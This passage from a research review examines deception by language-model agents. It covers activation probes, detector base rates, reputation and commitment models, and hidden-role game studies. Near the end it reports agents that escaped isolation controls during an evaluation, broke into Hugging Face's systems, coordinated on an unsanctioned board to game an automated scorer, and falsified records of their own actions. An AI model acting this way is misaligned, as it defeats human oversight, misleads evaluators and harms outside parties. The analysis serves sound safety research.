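If the speaker is a language model, a detector can examine its activations as well as its words. Activations are the numbers that each layer of the model produces as it processes text. A *linear probe* computes a score as a weighted sum of these numbers, and researchers can fit the weights so that dishonest text scores higher than honest text.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested such probes in a text version of the game *Among Us*. They trained the probes on activations from the middle layer of Microsoft's Phi-4, using examples from outside the game, such as answers written under instructions to pretend to be honest or dishonest. One of the probes reached an AUROC of 0.94 for detecting lies in the game and 0.99 for detecting deception, which they define more broadly as any statement or action meant to mislead.

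These scores are far above the results from text alone, but the probe may be detecting the impostor role rather than deception. GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels, and Golechha and Garriga-Alonso note that its deception label closely matches the impostor role. An impostor knows its role throughout the game, so its activations may reveal the role even when it says something innocent. The lower score for lying fits this explanation, because impostors sometimes tell the truth to gain trust. A harder test would compare an impostor's lies only with its own honest remarks.

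The researchers also looked for individual activation features that track deception. They found two that worked well for detection, but adjusting them did not make the model lie less, so the features may indicate deception without helping to cause it.

A probe on one model can also detect deception in a transcript from another. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, fed the records of Gemini agents through GLM-4.7-Flash and probed GLM's activations. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. It is less clear whether one probe can cover every kind of deception. *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites recent evidence that models may represent different forms of deception in different ways. If so, a probe trained on outright lies could miss statements that are true but misleading.

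The detectors differ in what they need to read, and so in who could use them during a game.

| Detector | What it reads | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, in Clay and colleagues | One message, with or without the earlier chat | Any player |
| Trained Qwen3-8B, in Saad and colleagues | Recent votes and quests, the latest discussion and its own earlier notes | A Good player |
| Listeners, in Agarwal and colleagues | The public discussion and what their own role tells them | Any player |
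| Probe, in Golechha and Garriga-Alonso | The speaker's activations | Whoever runs the speaker's model |
| Probe, in *AgentDecept* | A record of the agent's run, replayed through another model | Anyone with the record and a model whose activations they can read |

A Servant can't read the activations of an opponent running on another company's servers. That company could, but the Servant would benefit only if the company shared the result. Training or testing any of these detectors also requires examples with known answers.

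### When lies are rare

Even a good detector can flag mostly honest messages if few messages are deceptive. Suppose a detector flags 80% of deceptive messages and 10% of honest ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 messages, first at the rate of deception in Avalon-NLU and then at 2%, which might be realistic for agents that mostly have no reason to lie.

| | 18% deceptive | 2% deceptive |
|---|---|---|
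| Deceptive messages | 180 | 20 |
| Deceptive messages it flags | 144 | 16 |
| Honest messages | 820 | 980 |
| Honest messages it flags | 82 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are right | 64% | 14% |

In both columns, the detector catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 10% of honest messages. When only 2% of messages are lies, however, the wrongly flagged messages far outnumber the lies, and six out of seven flags are wrong. For half of its flags to be correct, the detector could flag no more than 1.6% of honest messages while still catching 80% of the lies.

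This problem is much milder when naming Evil players. In a five-player game, from a Servant's perspective, each of the other four players has a 50% chance of being Evil. A detector that caught 80% of Evil players and wrongly accused 10% of Good ones would be right in 89% of its accusations.

Making a detector more cautious doesn't always solve the problem. *AgentDecept* reports that its probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification when set to raise false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when set to 1%. The paper counts false alarms by turn and catches by run, but suppose the same rates held for the 1,000 messages above, 20 of which are lies. The first setting would catch about 11 lies and raise 20 false alarms, while the second would catch about four and raise 10. The share of flags that are correct would therefore fall from 37% to 28% at the stricter setting.

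## Reputation, verification and commitment

If lying hurt Bob more than it helped him, Erin could believe him without using a detector or judging how sincere he sounds. Messages stop being cheap talk when a lie damages the sender's reputation, the receiver can check the claim, or breaking a promise carries a penalty.

### When a long future makes honesty pay

Suppose Nadia asks Tom for money every year, and he learns the department's true need before her next request. Tom grants what she reports until he catches her exaggerating. From then on he ignores her and grants 0.50 every year.

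With a bias of 0.12, a lie that Tom believes saves Nadia at most *b*², or 0.014, because it gets her exactly the grant she wants. Losing his trust costs her 1/12, or 0.083, in every later year, which is the difference between her average losses under babbling and under honesty. Let δ be the weight she gives to next year compared with this one, which may simply be the chance that there will be a next year. Her later losses then add up to 0.083 × δ/(1 − δ), so she does best to be honest if:

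gain from one lie ≤ yearly value of being believed × δ/(1 − δ)

For Nadia, this holds if δ is at least 0.15. At a bias of 0.25, a single request cannot convey any information, but a δ of 0.43 is still enough for full honesty.

These figures are low because the example assumes that Tom catches every lie. If he caught only one in five, δ would have to be at least 0.46 instead of 0.15. Tom must also remember what Nadia did, and she must not be able to come back under another name. She must also want his trust. The Byzantine agent in the Stag Hunt did not want the other agents' trust, and it lied every round although they could see its record.

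A known final year can also prevent trust. At a bias of 0.25 or more, Tom has no reason to believe Nadia in the last year, however honest she has been. She therefore has no trust to protect in the year before, so he shouldn't believe her then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a small doubt about a player's payoffs can change this result. They studied a chain store facing a series of possible rivals, but the idea also applies here. If Tom thinks there is a slight chance that Nadia is honest by nature, a self-interested Nadia may imitate an honest one for years, because a single lie would give her away.

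### Honest until the stakes are high

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies how one agent decides whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. An adviser becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and this credibility can sustain a long relationship without a binding contract. The theory also describes when an adviser benefits from exploiting a good reputation.

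Suppose a client's adviser may secretly work for a rival. The client has £1,000 riding on the advice each week, except in week ten, when the amount is £50,000. A disloyal adviser gains whatever the client loses, and the client dismisses an adviser after the first lie. Lying in week one would earn the disloyal adviser £1,000 but lose the chance to earn £50,000, so the adviser tells the truth for nine weeks.

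If a disloyal adviser would report accurately for the first nine weeks, just as a loyal one would, nine accurate reports give the client no evidence about which kind she has. If she thought at the start that there was a 20% chance of disloyalty, she should still think so in week ten. The reports would be evidence of loyalty only if a disloyal adviser might have lied in one of those weeks.

People seem to protect their credibility. *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) reports an experiment in which participants led a joint venture, and investing was often better for the leader than for the followers. Only the leaders knew the likely returns, and they sometimes chose not to recommend a profitable investment so that they could keep their followers' trust.

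One response to the risk of betrayal is to begin with small stakes. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) models a relationship in which the receiver, rather than the sender, has a reputation to protect. For example, a manufacturer knows the state of demand and recommends a price to a retailer, who may secretly prefer a higher one. The manufacturer reports demand truthfully as long as the retailer has always followed its recommendations.

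With two periods left, a biased retailer who follows the recommendation now gives up *b*² times the current stakes. If she ignores it, the manufacturer stops telling her anything useful, and she loses a quarter of the later stakes. She is therefore willing to follow it only if the later stakes are at least 4*b*² times the current ones. If *b* is 1, the stakes have to quadruple each period. Over three periods, 5% of the total business then falls in the first, 19% in the second and 76% in the third.

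The biased retailer still does as she likes in the last period, when most of the business is at stake. If *b* is 1 and the retailer started with a bad reputation, there is a 50% chance in that period that she is biased, even if her record is perfect. Both sides still prefer this arrangement to one that exposes a biased retailer at the start, because the manufacturer would then tell her nothing from the beginning.

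### Reputations in repeated Avalon

Ellawela ran 188 games of Avalon, 50 of them with the same five GPT-5.1 agents playing under fixed names. After each game, all the roles became public, and each agent wrote comments on the others and could read its comments in later games. Over the 50 games, the agents cited earlier games 105 times in their discussions.

Ellawela counted favourable words such as "trustworthy" in the comments. After 20 games, Alice had received 76 and Diana 63, while Bob had 42 and Eve 29. From game 21 to game 50, Alice and Diana went on approved teams a combined 150 times, 46% more than the 103 for Bob and Eve. Excluding the times leaders picked themselves, the difference was still 38%.

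However, the agents had little reason to trust Alice more than Eve. The program dealt new roles for every game, so each agent had a 40% chance of being Evil regardless of its past behavior. All five agents were also copies of one model, so any lasting differences between them had to come from their names, their memories or the roles they happened to be dealt.

The agents also wrote their comments after learning the roles. They called Bob "straightforward" 27 times when he had been Good and never when he had been Evil. Ellawela suggests that agents learn to recognize how a player behaves in each role, but an agent that has just learned that Bob was Evil is unlikely to call him straightforward, however he played. A player who happened to be Good more often in the first 20 games would collect more praise, and one who was Good more often afterwards would probably go on more teams. A good test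 of whether the reviews affect team selection would be to swap the names in the agents' notes and see whether Eve goes on more teams when the others have Alice's reviews under her name.

Memories of earlier games could still help a player who used them to learn how others behave in each role, instead of simply trusting old allies. If Bob always goes quiet when he is Evil, his silence in the current game is a clue that he is Evil again. In game 35, Bob warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap", because a trusted player might be Evil this time, and Eve suggested a new pair.

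Ellawela also ran 60 games with memory and 60 without, ten of each for every group size from five to ten players. Evil won 40 of the games with memory and 48 of those without. Memory may have helped Good a little, but the difference could be due to chance, and in the five-player games Evil won six out of ten both with and without memory.

Roles don't change within a game, so a record of successful quests is some evidence of a player's loyalty. An Evil player who uses the "sleeper agent" strategy builds such a record and exploits it later, as in Sobel's theory. Evil can allow at most two successful quests without having to rely on guessing who Merlin is. In one of Ellawela's games, Eve played Success on the first and third quests before sabotaging a later one.

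Evil players let early quests succeed in 9 of 12 games (75%) at medium or high reasoning effort, and in 27 of 76 games (36%) at low effort. Ellawela concludes that more reasoning supports more patient deception. This is plausible, but 9 out of 12 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 45% to over 90%. The rate was also slightly lower at high effort (four games out of six) than at medium effort (five out of six).

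The low-effort figure mostly comes from other sets of games, some of them without memory. In the six low-effort games from the set that varied reasoning effort, Evil players never passed early. The other sets seem to contain only 70 five-player games, so the 76 games may include these six. The prompts also told Evil players to deceive while appearing trustworthy, so the comparison measures how well they followed that instruction and gives little evidence about whether they would deceive without it.

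### Allies who break their deals

The game in *Cooperate to Compete* gives agents a better reason to care about their reputations, because each player keeps the same goal throughout a long game. Four players fight over 12 territories, as in the board game *Risk*, and each has a secret goal of controlling two particular regions. The first player to reach their goal wins. Players can make deals in private conversations of up to eight messages, but the rules don't enforce these deals.

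The researchers ran 82 games in which one person faced three language models, and also ran models-only games from the same starting positions. People kept 65% of their agreements, a mixed group of six models kept 70%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the six, kept 78%. Only the gap between people and Gemini is clear. The gap between people and the mixed group could easily be chance (p = 0.43), although the paper's summary describes people as significantly less reliable than language models.

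An agent can also keep all its agreements and still be dishonest, for example by hiding that it needs its partner's territory. Gemini deceived its partner in 31% of its negotiations, compared with 20% for the mixed group, according to a GPT-5.2 judge that could read some of the agents' private reasoning.

The researchers then gave one agent in each game extra instructions and compared its results over 162 starting positions.

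| Change to the agent | Negotiations with deception | Agreements kept | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 71% | 22% |
| Told to stay with one partner | 7% | 77% | 17% |
| Told to deceive when necessary | 83% | 62% | 33% |
| No negotiation allowed | – | – | 12% |

Agents that deceived their partners won more often, and agents that couldn't talk won least. The deceptive agents still kept most of their agreements, so much of their advantage must have come from something other than breaking deals.

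Reputation did little to stop betrayals, probably because few players learn of each one. Players see only their own and neighboring territories, and the actions they take or suffer. A victim can tell the others, but the accusation is also cheap talk. The game ends as soon as somebody wins, so nobody can punish the winner's last betrayal. In one game, Yellow betrayed Green early on. After Blue betrayed Yellow, Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, used Blue's support for several more turns, and then betrayed Blue to win.

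The researchers suggest that dealing repeatedly with one partner makes agents more reliable. The 77% figure fits this, but the agent also had an instruction to return to its partner "regardless of circumstances", which is a direct request for loyalty. A better test would limit the agent to one partner and include no instructions on how to treat that partner.

Agents might behave better if everyone could see who keeps their word. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) study a game in which agents build industry and armies while drawing on a shared natural resource, and everyone loses if it runs out. Agents can announce whom they will attack next, and some of them learn how often their neighbours' past announcements matched their actions.

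Agents with this record used less of the shared resource. Telling agents how much of the resource was left also reduced both their use of it and their lying. Agents lied even without explicit permission. Allowing them to lie mostly led them to bluff or divert attention more often, rather than to betray others directly.

### When silence gives the answer away

A receiver who can check a claim doesn't need to trust the sender. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that in some cases she can also learn from what the sender leaves out.

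Suppose applicants for a flat earn anything from £20,000 to £60,000, with every income equally likely. They can show the landlord their payslips, which they can't forge, or say nothing. If nobody shows any, the landlord assumes each applicant earns the average, £40,000. Everyone who earns more than that has a reason to show their payslips. The silent applicants now earn £30,000 on average, so those who earn more than £30,000 show theirs too. This continues until silence means an income of £20,000, and the landlord knows what everyone earns.

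This works only if the landlord knows that every applicant has payslips and can show them at no cost. If 20% of the applicants have none, perhaps because they have just started work, the landlord can no longer infer a low income from silence. Applicants who earn less than about £32,400 can then withhold their payslips, because the landlord's estimate for a silent applicant is also about £32,400.

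Every applicant must also want the landlord to think they earn more. In Avalon, this condition fails for Merlin. Suppose players could show their role cards. In a game without special roles, every Good player would show theirs, and the two who refused would be Evil. But with Merlin in the game, if both Servants showed their cards, only three players would be left. The Assassin knows his partner, so he would recognize the third player as Merlin. Good players would have to keep some cards hidden to protect him, and refusing to show a card would no longer prove that a player is Evil.

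Receivers can often check only some claims. If a sender gains 1 point from an undetected lie and loses 4 from a detected one, checking one claim in five at random removes the expected gain. If the penalty were only 1 point, the receiver would have to check half the claims. In both cases, the sender must not know in advance which claims the receiver will check.

In many settings, such as the MixTalk game in *Verification Required*, the sender knows which kinds of claims the receiver can check. It can tell the truth about those and lie about the rest. When Bob says that he was on the first quest and that it succeeded, the others can confirm both facts from the record. This may make them more willing to believe him when he says that he played Success on the second quest, which they can't check. A sensible receiver would give him little credit for true statements that he couldn't have lied about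 without being caught.

Trained detectors offer another partial check, but a penalty based on one would also fall on honest senders whom the detector wrongly flagged.

### What a penalty changes

A penalty can make a promise worth keeping even if the agents never meet again. In Shi and colleagues' Diner's Dilemma, an agent that orders the expensive dish while the other four order the cheap one gets 6.8 points, 3.8 more than if it had also ordered the cheap dish. A fine of 4 points for not ordering the dish it announced would remove this gain. If only half of the violations were fined, the fine would have to be more than 7.6 points.

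However, an agent could avoid the fine by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering it. This is its best choice whatever the others announce, so all five would tell the truth and get 2 points each, as Claude and GPT-5.2 eventually did without a fine. Penalizing broken promises makes announcements more reliable without giving anyone a reason to promise something useful.

A conditional contract can solve this problem. Suppose each agent may sign an agreement to order the cheap dish or lose 4 points, which takes effect only if all five sign. If everyone signs, each gets 3 points. If anyone refuses, each gets 2. An agent therefore loses nothing by signing, and it gains a point if the others sign too. The contract needs someone who can see what each agent ordered and impose the penalty.

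Letting agents punish each other is riskier, since agents in Madmoun and Lahlou's public goods game sometimes punished others that had said they would cooperate. *Cooperate to Compete* suggests taking troops from players who break deals, but leaves this for future work.

Reputation can't always replace a binding commitment. In *Persuasion for the Long-Run*, Best and Quigley (2016) studied a sender who advises one short-lived receiver after another, when only noisy evidence of what the sender knew is available afterwards. They found that the sender can do as well through reputation as through commitment only if the best strategy it could commit to is honest.

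Suppose that 30% of a firm's products are good and that customers buy a recommended product if it is at least 50% likely to be good. A firm that could commit to a recommendation policy would recommend every good product and three in seven of the bad ones, and so sell 60% of its products. Without that commitment, it would be tempted to recommend more of the bad ones. Customers would have trouble telling whether a disappointing purchase was a bad product the policy allowed or a sign that the firm had cheated.

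### Penalizing lies without knowing the truth

A fine for lying normally requires someone to show that the statement was false. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a penalty for an online marketplace that can't verify its product listings. Language models act as the merchants and write the listings. Under pressure to outsell competitors, the models invented product features at rates of 63% to 80%, even when instructed to be honest.

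Customer complaints are the marketplace's only evidence of deception. Some misled buyers never complain, and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. If every complaint lowered a merchant's rating, honest merchants' ratings would fall too. Yang and colleagues therefore ignore complaints up to a threshold, about 7.5% in their setting, and lower the rating in proportion to the complaints above that threshold.

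The penalty also grows with the merchant's rating. For the same number of excess complaints, a merchant with five stars loses 4.6 times as much as one with no stars. The reasoning is that buyers examine a trusted merchant's claims less closely, so each complaint stands for more misled buyers. The marketplace can't measure this difference, so the researchers had to assume a figure.

In the simulations, the penalty left honest merchants unharmed and gave the best overall results of the policies compared, with all four models tested. Part of the benefit arises because merchants with low ratings sell less, so they mislead fewer buyers even if they keep lying.

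To change the merchants' own behavior, Yang and colleagues added a short reminder to a merchant's prompt whenever its rating fell, telling it to watch its rating and sales and to reconsider anything that might have reduced them. Merchants that received the reminder invented far fewer features than merchants whose ratings stayed high whatever they wrote. Neither sending a different note at the same times nor simply stating the rating rule in the prompt had the same effect.

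Yang and colleagues describe this as honesty out of self-interest. The models responded to the loss of sales, but they apparently needed help connecting it to their own false claims. Agents in a standard economic model are assumed to make this connection, so a penalty that works in theory may fail with a language model that doesn't make it.

The threshold also lets merchants mislead a few buyers without penalty. For example, if 5% of satisfied buyers and half of misled buyers complain, a merchant could mislead about one buyer in 18 before its complaint rate passed 7.5%. The researchers report that the penalty still works against merchants who exploit this.

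## Whether the results hold in working agent systems

Yang and colleagues' merchants sold imaginary products to simulated buyers, and nearly all the other evidence so far also comes from games and simulations. Applying it to agents that do real work takes an argument like this:

1. Language-model agents deceive others when a game rewards deception.
2. Working systems sometimes reward deception too.
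3. Therefore, language-model agents will sometimes deceive others in working systems.

The first premise has a good deal of support. The second is plausible, because a merchant that exaggerates may sell more, and an agent that reports a failed task as finished may get a better score. But the conclusion follows only if the agents deceive because of the reward. If they deceive because the game's rules encourage it, or because the researchers' questions prompt it, they might behave differently in working systems.

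### Lying within the rules

The rules of Avalon allow a Minion to lie, and the other players expect it. *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) borrows the term "magic circle" from writers on games for a setting in which players suspend the ordinary social rules. A model that recognizes such a setting may be playing a part when it lies. Strategy guides for well-known games are also common online, so a model may be repeating tactics from its training data. Ellawela's agents, for example, could have learned the "sleeper agent" strategy from a forum.

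One reply is that an agent's ability to deceive matters whether or not it is disposed to deceive. An agent that can hide its role in a game could also hide its purpose when an operator or attacker tells it to, and its victims would be no better off because it was playing a role. But this supports only the weaker conclusion that agents could deceive on request. It also depends on how well agents can deceive, and an Avalon win rate is a poor measure of that.

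Permission to lie may matter less than the objection implies. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents that bid against each other had deception rates above 84% even when their prompts didn't mention deception. When the prompts explicitly allowed it, a measure of the amount of deception in GPT-5's bids rose from 0.64 to 0.78, but this did not help the agents win. Still, people expect some exaggeration in a sales pitch, so a prompt that doesn't mention deception doesn't really forbid it.

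### A game where the liars volunteer

LieCraft is a hidden-role game that Olson and colleagues designed partly to meet these objections. It is new, so models can't have been trained on guides to it, and players choose their own roles. At the start of each of three missions, five players secretly choose to be Cooperators or Defectors, and the Defectors learn what everyone chose. Each mission has up to five events. In each event, every player plays one card from a shared hand, and the players then see all five cards but not who played which.

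A lone Defector earns a bonus if it plays at least three harmful cards over a mission and the Cooperators don't correctly accuse it. Even five Cooperators playing as well as possible have to play three harmful cards in about 9% of missions, so a Defector can always blame bad luck.

The game has ten themes, all with the same mechanics. In the insurance theme, for instance, Cooperators approve claims fairly and Defectors deny as many as they can for profit. Twelve models played more than 1,000 games. The table shows how often some of the models chose to be Defectors.

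| Model | Fantasy | Finance | Hospital | Insurance | All ten themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 29% | 10% | 3% | 1% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 | 88% | 17% | 21% | 5% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15% | 85% | 64% | 0% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 87% | 71% | 77% | 80% |
| Average of all 12 models | 40% | 46% | 27% | 14% | 28% |

The game-like setting seems to encourage defection, but it can't fully explain it. Models defected on average 40% of the time in the fantasy theme and 25% across the eight realistic themes in which defecting is the unethical choice. (In the remaining theme, the Cooperators are committing a crime.) If models defected only because they recognized a game, they would do so mainly in the fantasy theme. Qwen2.5 did, but Gemma 3 27B mostly did the opposite, and Gemini defected most of the time in every theme.

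Olson and colleagues conclude that all twelve models are willing to act unethically, but their evidence about Claude is weak. Claude defected in only about 0.5% of missions in those eight themes. If it played each theme about equally often, more than 90% of its defections came from the fantasy and criminal themes.

LieCraft also permits deception. In every theme, the prompt explains the rules, including the Defector role and the points it can earn, and the designers set the points so that both roles would be worth choosing. A model that defects in the hospital theme may simply be choosing the option that scores better in a game about a hospital.

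But training appears to affect the choice. When the researchers altered some open models to make them refuse fewer requests, the Gemma and DeepSeek models defected much more often under the same rules. The altered models were also worse at winning.

A GPT-4o judge classed at most 9% of any model's successful deceptive speech as outright falsehood. Most models mainly tried to influence the discussion, much as the *Among Us* players mostly gave vague answers. But the judge counted blame-shifting separately, and a Defector who answers an accusation by accusing a Cooperator is usually lying too. All of the two Gemma models' successful deception was classed as blame-shifting.

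Models that were better at identifying Defectors also tended to do better as Defectors. Olson and colleagues infer that the two skills develop together, but in Mirakhor's study, larger models were better at detection and no better at deception. The models tested in LieCraft all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may show a different pattern.

### A settlement short of water

The format of a test can also encourage deceit, as the planning step in *When Agents Lie* may have done. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues kept a private plan but dropped the required announcement and the payoff table. In their test, four GPT-5.4 agents explore four regions around a settlement, which starts with 10 units of food and 8 of water and uses one unit of each per round. If either runs out within ten rounds, everyone loses.

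Each agent sees only its own region. In every round it writes a private plan, may send one public and one private message, and then moves, gathers supplies, deposits them or stays put. The cooperative agents' goal is "Ensure settlement survival", and the competitive agents' goal is to end with the most resources. The mixed groups have two cooperative agents, one competitive agent and one that has to visit every region. The researchers ran 50 games with each kind of group, or 6,000 agent turns in total.

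| Group | Messages per agent per round | Messages labeled deceptive | Turns with planned deception | Share of those turns without a deceptive message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cooperative | 0.86 | 28.65% | 4.75% | 61% |
| Mixed | 0.74 | 19.31% | 10.15% | 85% |
| All competitive | 0.41 | 21.65% | 24.65% | 93% |

The agents with the least reason to deceive apparently did so most often. This is evidence about deception only if the researchers labeled the messages accurately.

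### What the labels count

Fixed rules compared each message with a log of what the sender had personally seen. If one agent finds five units of gold in the Mines and tells a second agent who has never been there, and the second agent then reports that the Mines have five gold, the rules label this true message a fabrication. Shi defends the rule in his thesis, arguing that the second agent passes off someone else's observation as its own. Under the prompt, agents should use reports for what they observed. But the only formats are reports and promises, so an agent has no better way to pass on useful news, which cooperative agents have the most reason to do.

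Another rule labels a message a fabrication if it mentions a discovery, using words such as "found", when the log contains no discovery event. Read literally, the rule would give that label to an agent's truthful message that it found food that had been in the region from the start.

A message counts as an omission only if the sender saw something and says that nothing happened. A message that mentions the food in the sender's region but leaves out an approaching drought doesn't count. Vague wording sometimes counts as distortion, for example when the sender reports "some" water and there are at least five units.

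None of these labels requires an intention to mislead. In one game from an earlier set, a cooperative GPT-5.4-mini agent in the Forest could see one unit of food and no water, but reported in the first round that it had found three units of water. The false report could only hurt the settlement the agent was supposed to save. Like Carol's accusation of Alice, it looks like an honest error. Shi also thinks the cooperative agents mostly made things up when they were uncertain and had no plan to deceive.

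To measure planning, a GPT-5.4 judge compared each agent's private plan with what it then did. Most planned deception meant staying quiet or sending only messages that passed the rules. Multiplying the last two columns of the table shows that agents planned a deception and sent a matching deceptive message in only 1.5% to 1.9% of turns, whatever their goals. Competition barely changed this rate, but it made agents withhold much more.

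Withholding information is not always deception either. An agent that keeps quiet about some gold may just leave the others unaware of it. It deceives them only if it intends them to infer from its silence that there is none.

The prompt also encouraged agents to withhold information. The researchers told them to consider "what's in your interest to share or keep private" and asked for a strategy that included what they would not share. Agents were also told that they would be ranked by personal gold if the settlement survived, which gave even the cooperative ones a reason to keep quiet. The prompts use the word "strategy", although the researchers describe them as free of references to deception or strategy.

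The figures for planned deception also depend on the scoring method. Shi's appendix gives a second set of results for the competitive group, with the same survival rate and number of messages but planned deception in 42% of turns instead of 25%. These look like the same games scored twice, and Shi mentions that the scoring method changed.

### Agents on an unsanctioned message board

In July 2026, a test at OpenAI produced evidence from outside a designed game of deception. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models, mainly an internal research model, were running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that an outside assessment of the models'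 behavior informed OpenAI's analysis.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, carried out that assessment. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Many agents on the board had tasks that the testers did not know were impossible, so these agents all had an interest in finding a general way to get a passing score from the automated scorer.

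The agents relied heavily on what others told them. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and many of the agents that accepted them passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Some agents risked their own chance of passing by running experiments to get information for the group. Some of them believed they had already spoiled their chances, so they may have thought they had little to lose.

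The agents also shared a false belief, based on a paper about the test, that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. The agent that had started the board told a newcomer that this check was strict, and the newcomer became the coordinator. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI had never implemented the check. Much of the group's work was aimed at getting around this check, and the attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

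This looks like misplaced trust rather than deception among the agents. The agent that described the check apparently believed what it said and had nothing to gain by misleading others who wanted the same result. Its message was cheap talk between agents with a common interest, like Susan's announcement to Roberto, so by Farrell and Rabin's reasoning the newcomer had good reason to think it sincere. But a sincere sender can be wrong, so the newcomer also needed to know how the sender had learned about the check and whether anyone had confirmed it.

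The LessWrong copy of the investigators' report describes one agent that did not go along with the group. It judged that another agent's activity was malicious and refused to take part.

The agents did try to deceive the evaluators. They researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained successful falsification, all of it small-scale. No rule permitted this, and the agents expected a better score from it. This fits the argument from games to deployment better than anything in LieCraft does, although the agents targeted the scorer and not another agent. The evidence still comes from a test, and an agent might treat a hacking challenge as a kind of game.

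Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and their data lacked some of the communication. Some of the 700 agents may therefore have lied to each other without the investigators noticing.

### False claims without a liar

A false claim can spread through a group even if every agent is honest. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave some agents a false passage relevant to a question and had groups of three discuss the answer. The questions covered common sense, factual knowledge and moral judgment. Reading such a passage reduced the accuracy of an agent working alone by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and task.

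To find out what discussion adds, the researchers compared it with a majority vote among three copies of the model that never talked, with the same number misinformed. A vote limits the damage as long as misinformed agents are in the minority. Suppose an agent is normally right 80% of the time, but only 30% after reading the passage. If three agents answer independently, the majority is right 74% of the time with one misinformed agent and 43% with two.

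With one misinformed agent, discussion was never significantly better than the silent vote. On the moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models tested, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded the others instead of being outvoted. With two or three misinformed agents, discussion was up to 24 points better for two of the models, but the third benefited only on some tasks. The researchers used only passages that other models had judged to be misleading, so ordinary errors would probably do less harm.

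When an uninformed agent disagreed with a peer, it switched to the peer's answer no more often if the peer was misinformed than if the peer was also uninformed. But misinformed agents disagreed with their peers far more often (in 50 to 93% of pairs, compared with 7 to 39%), so they had more chances to persuade another agent. A one-sentence warning that the extra material might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points when the agents decided by vote.

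The spread of a claim also depends on which agents read each other's messages. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) finds that an error grows in its early stages if β × ρ is greater than δ, where β is the rate at which agents pass the error to each neighbor, δ is the rate at which they correct it, and ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the communication network, a measure of how densely connected it is. Suppose β is 0.05 and δ is 0.30. Among ten agents who all read each other's messages, ρ is 9, so β × ρ is 0.45 and the error grows. Among ten agents in a ring, ρ is 2, so β × ρ is 0.10 and the error dies out.

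In most of that paper's tests, plainly stated falsehoods hardly spread. Falsehoods did much more damage when their wording suited the sender's role and hid their purpose. Later corrections worked less well because more of the agents' shared material already contained the error.

A false claim may keep spreading after the agent that introduced it is removed. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), honest agents could combine scattered evidence to work out what had happened, but one deceptive agent with a key piece of evidence often misled them. Some honest agents kept passing on the false evidence after the deceptive agent had left the group. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes a similar loop in which honest agents accept a made-up claim, remember it and republish it, so that it looks like new evidence to others.

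This helps explain Shi's rule about second-hand reports. If five agents each say that the Mines have five gold, a receiver may count five witnesses when only one agent has been there. If that agent is wrong, the other four make its error look like a well-supported fact by leaving out where they got the information, though calling them deceptive is too harsh.
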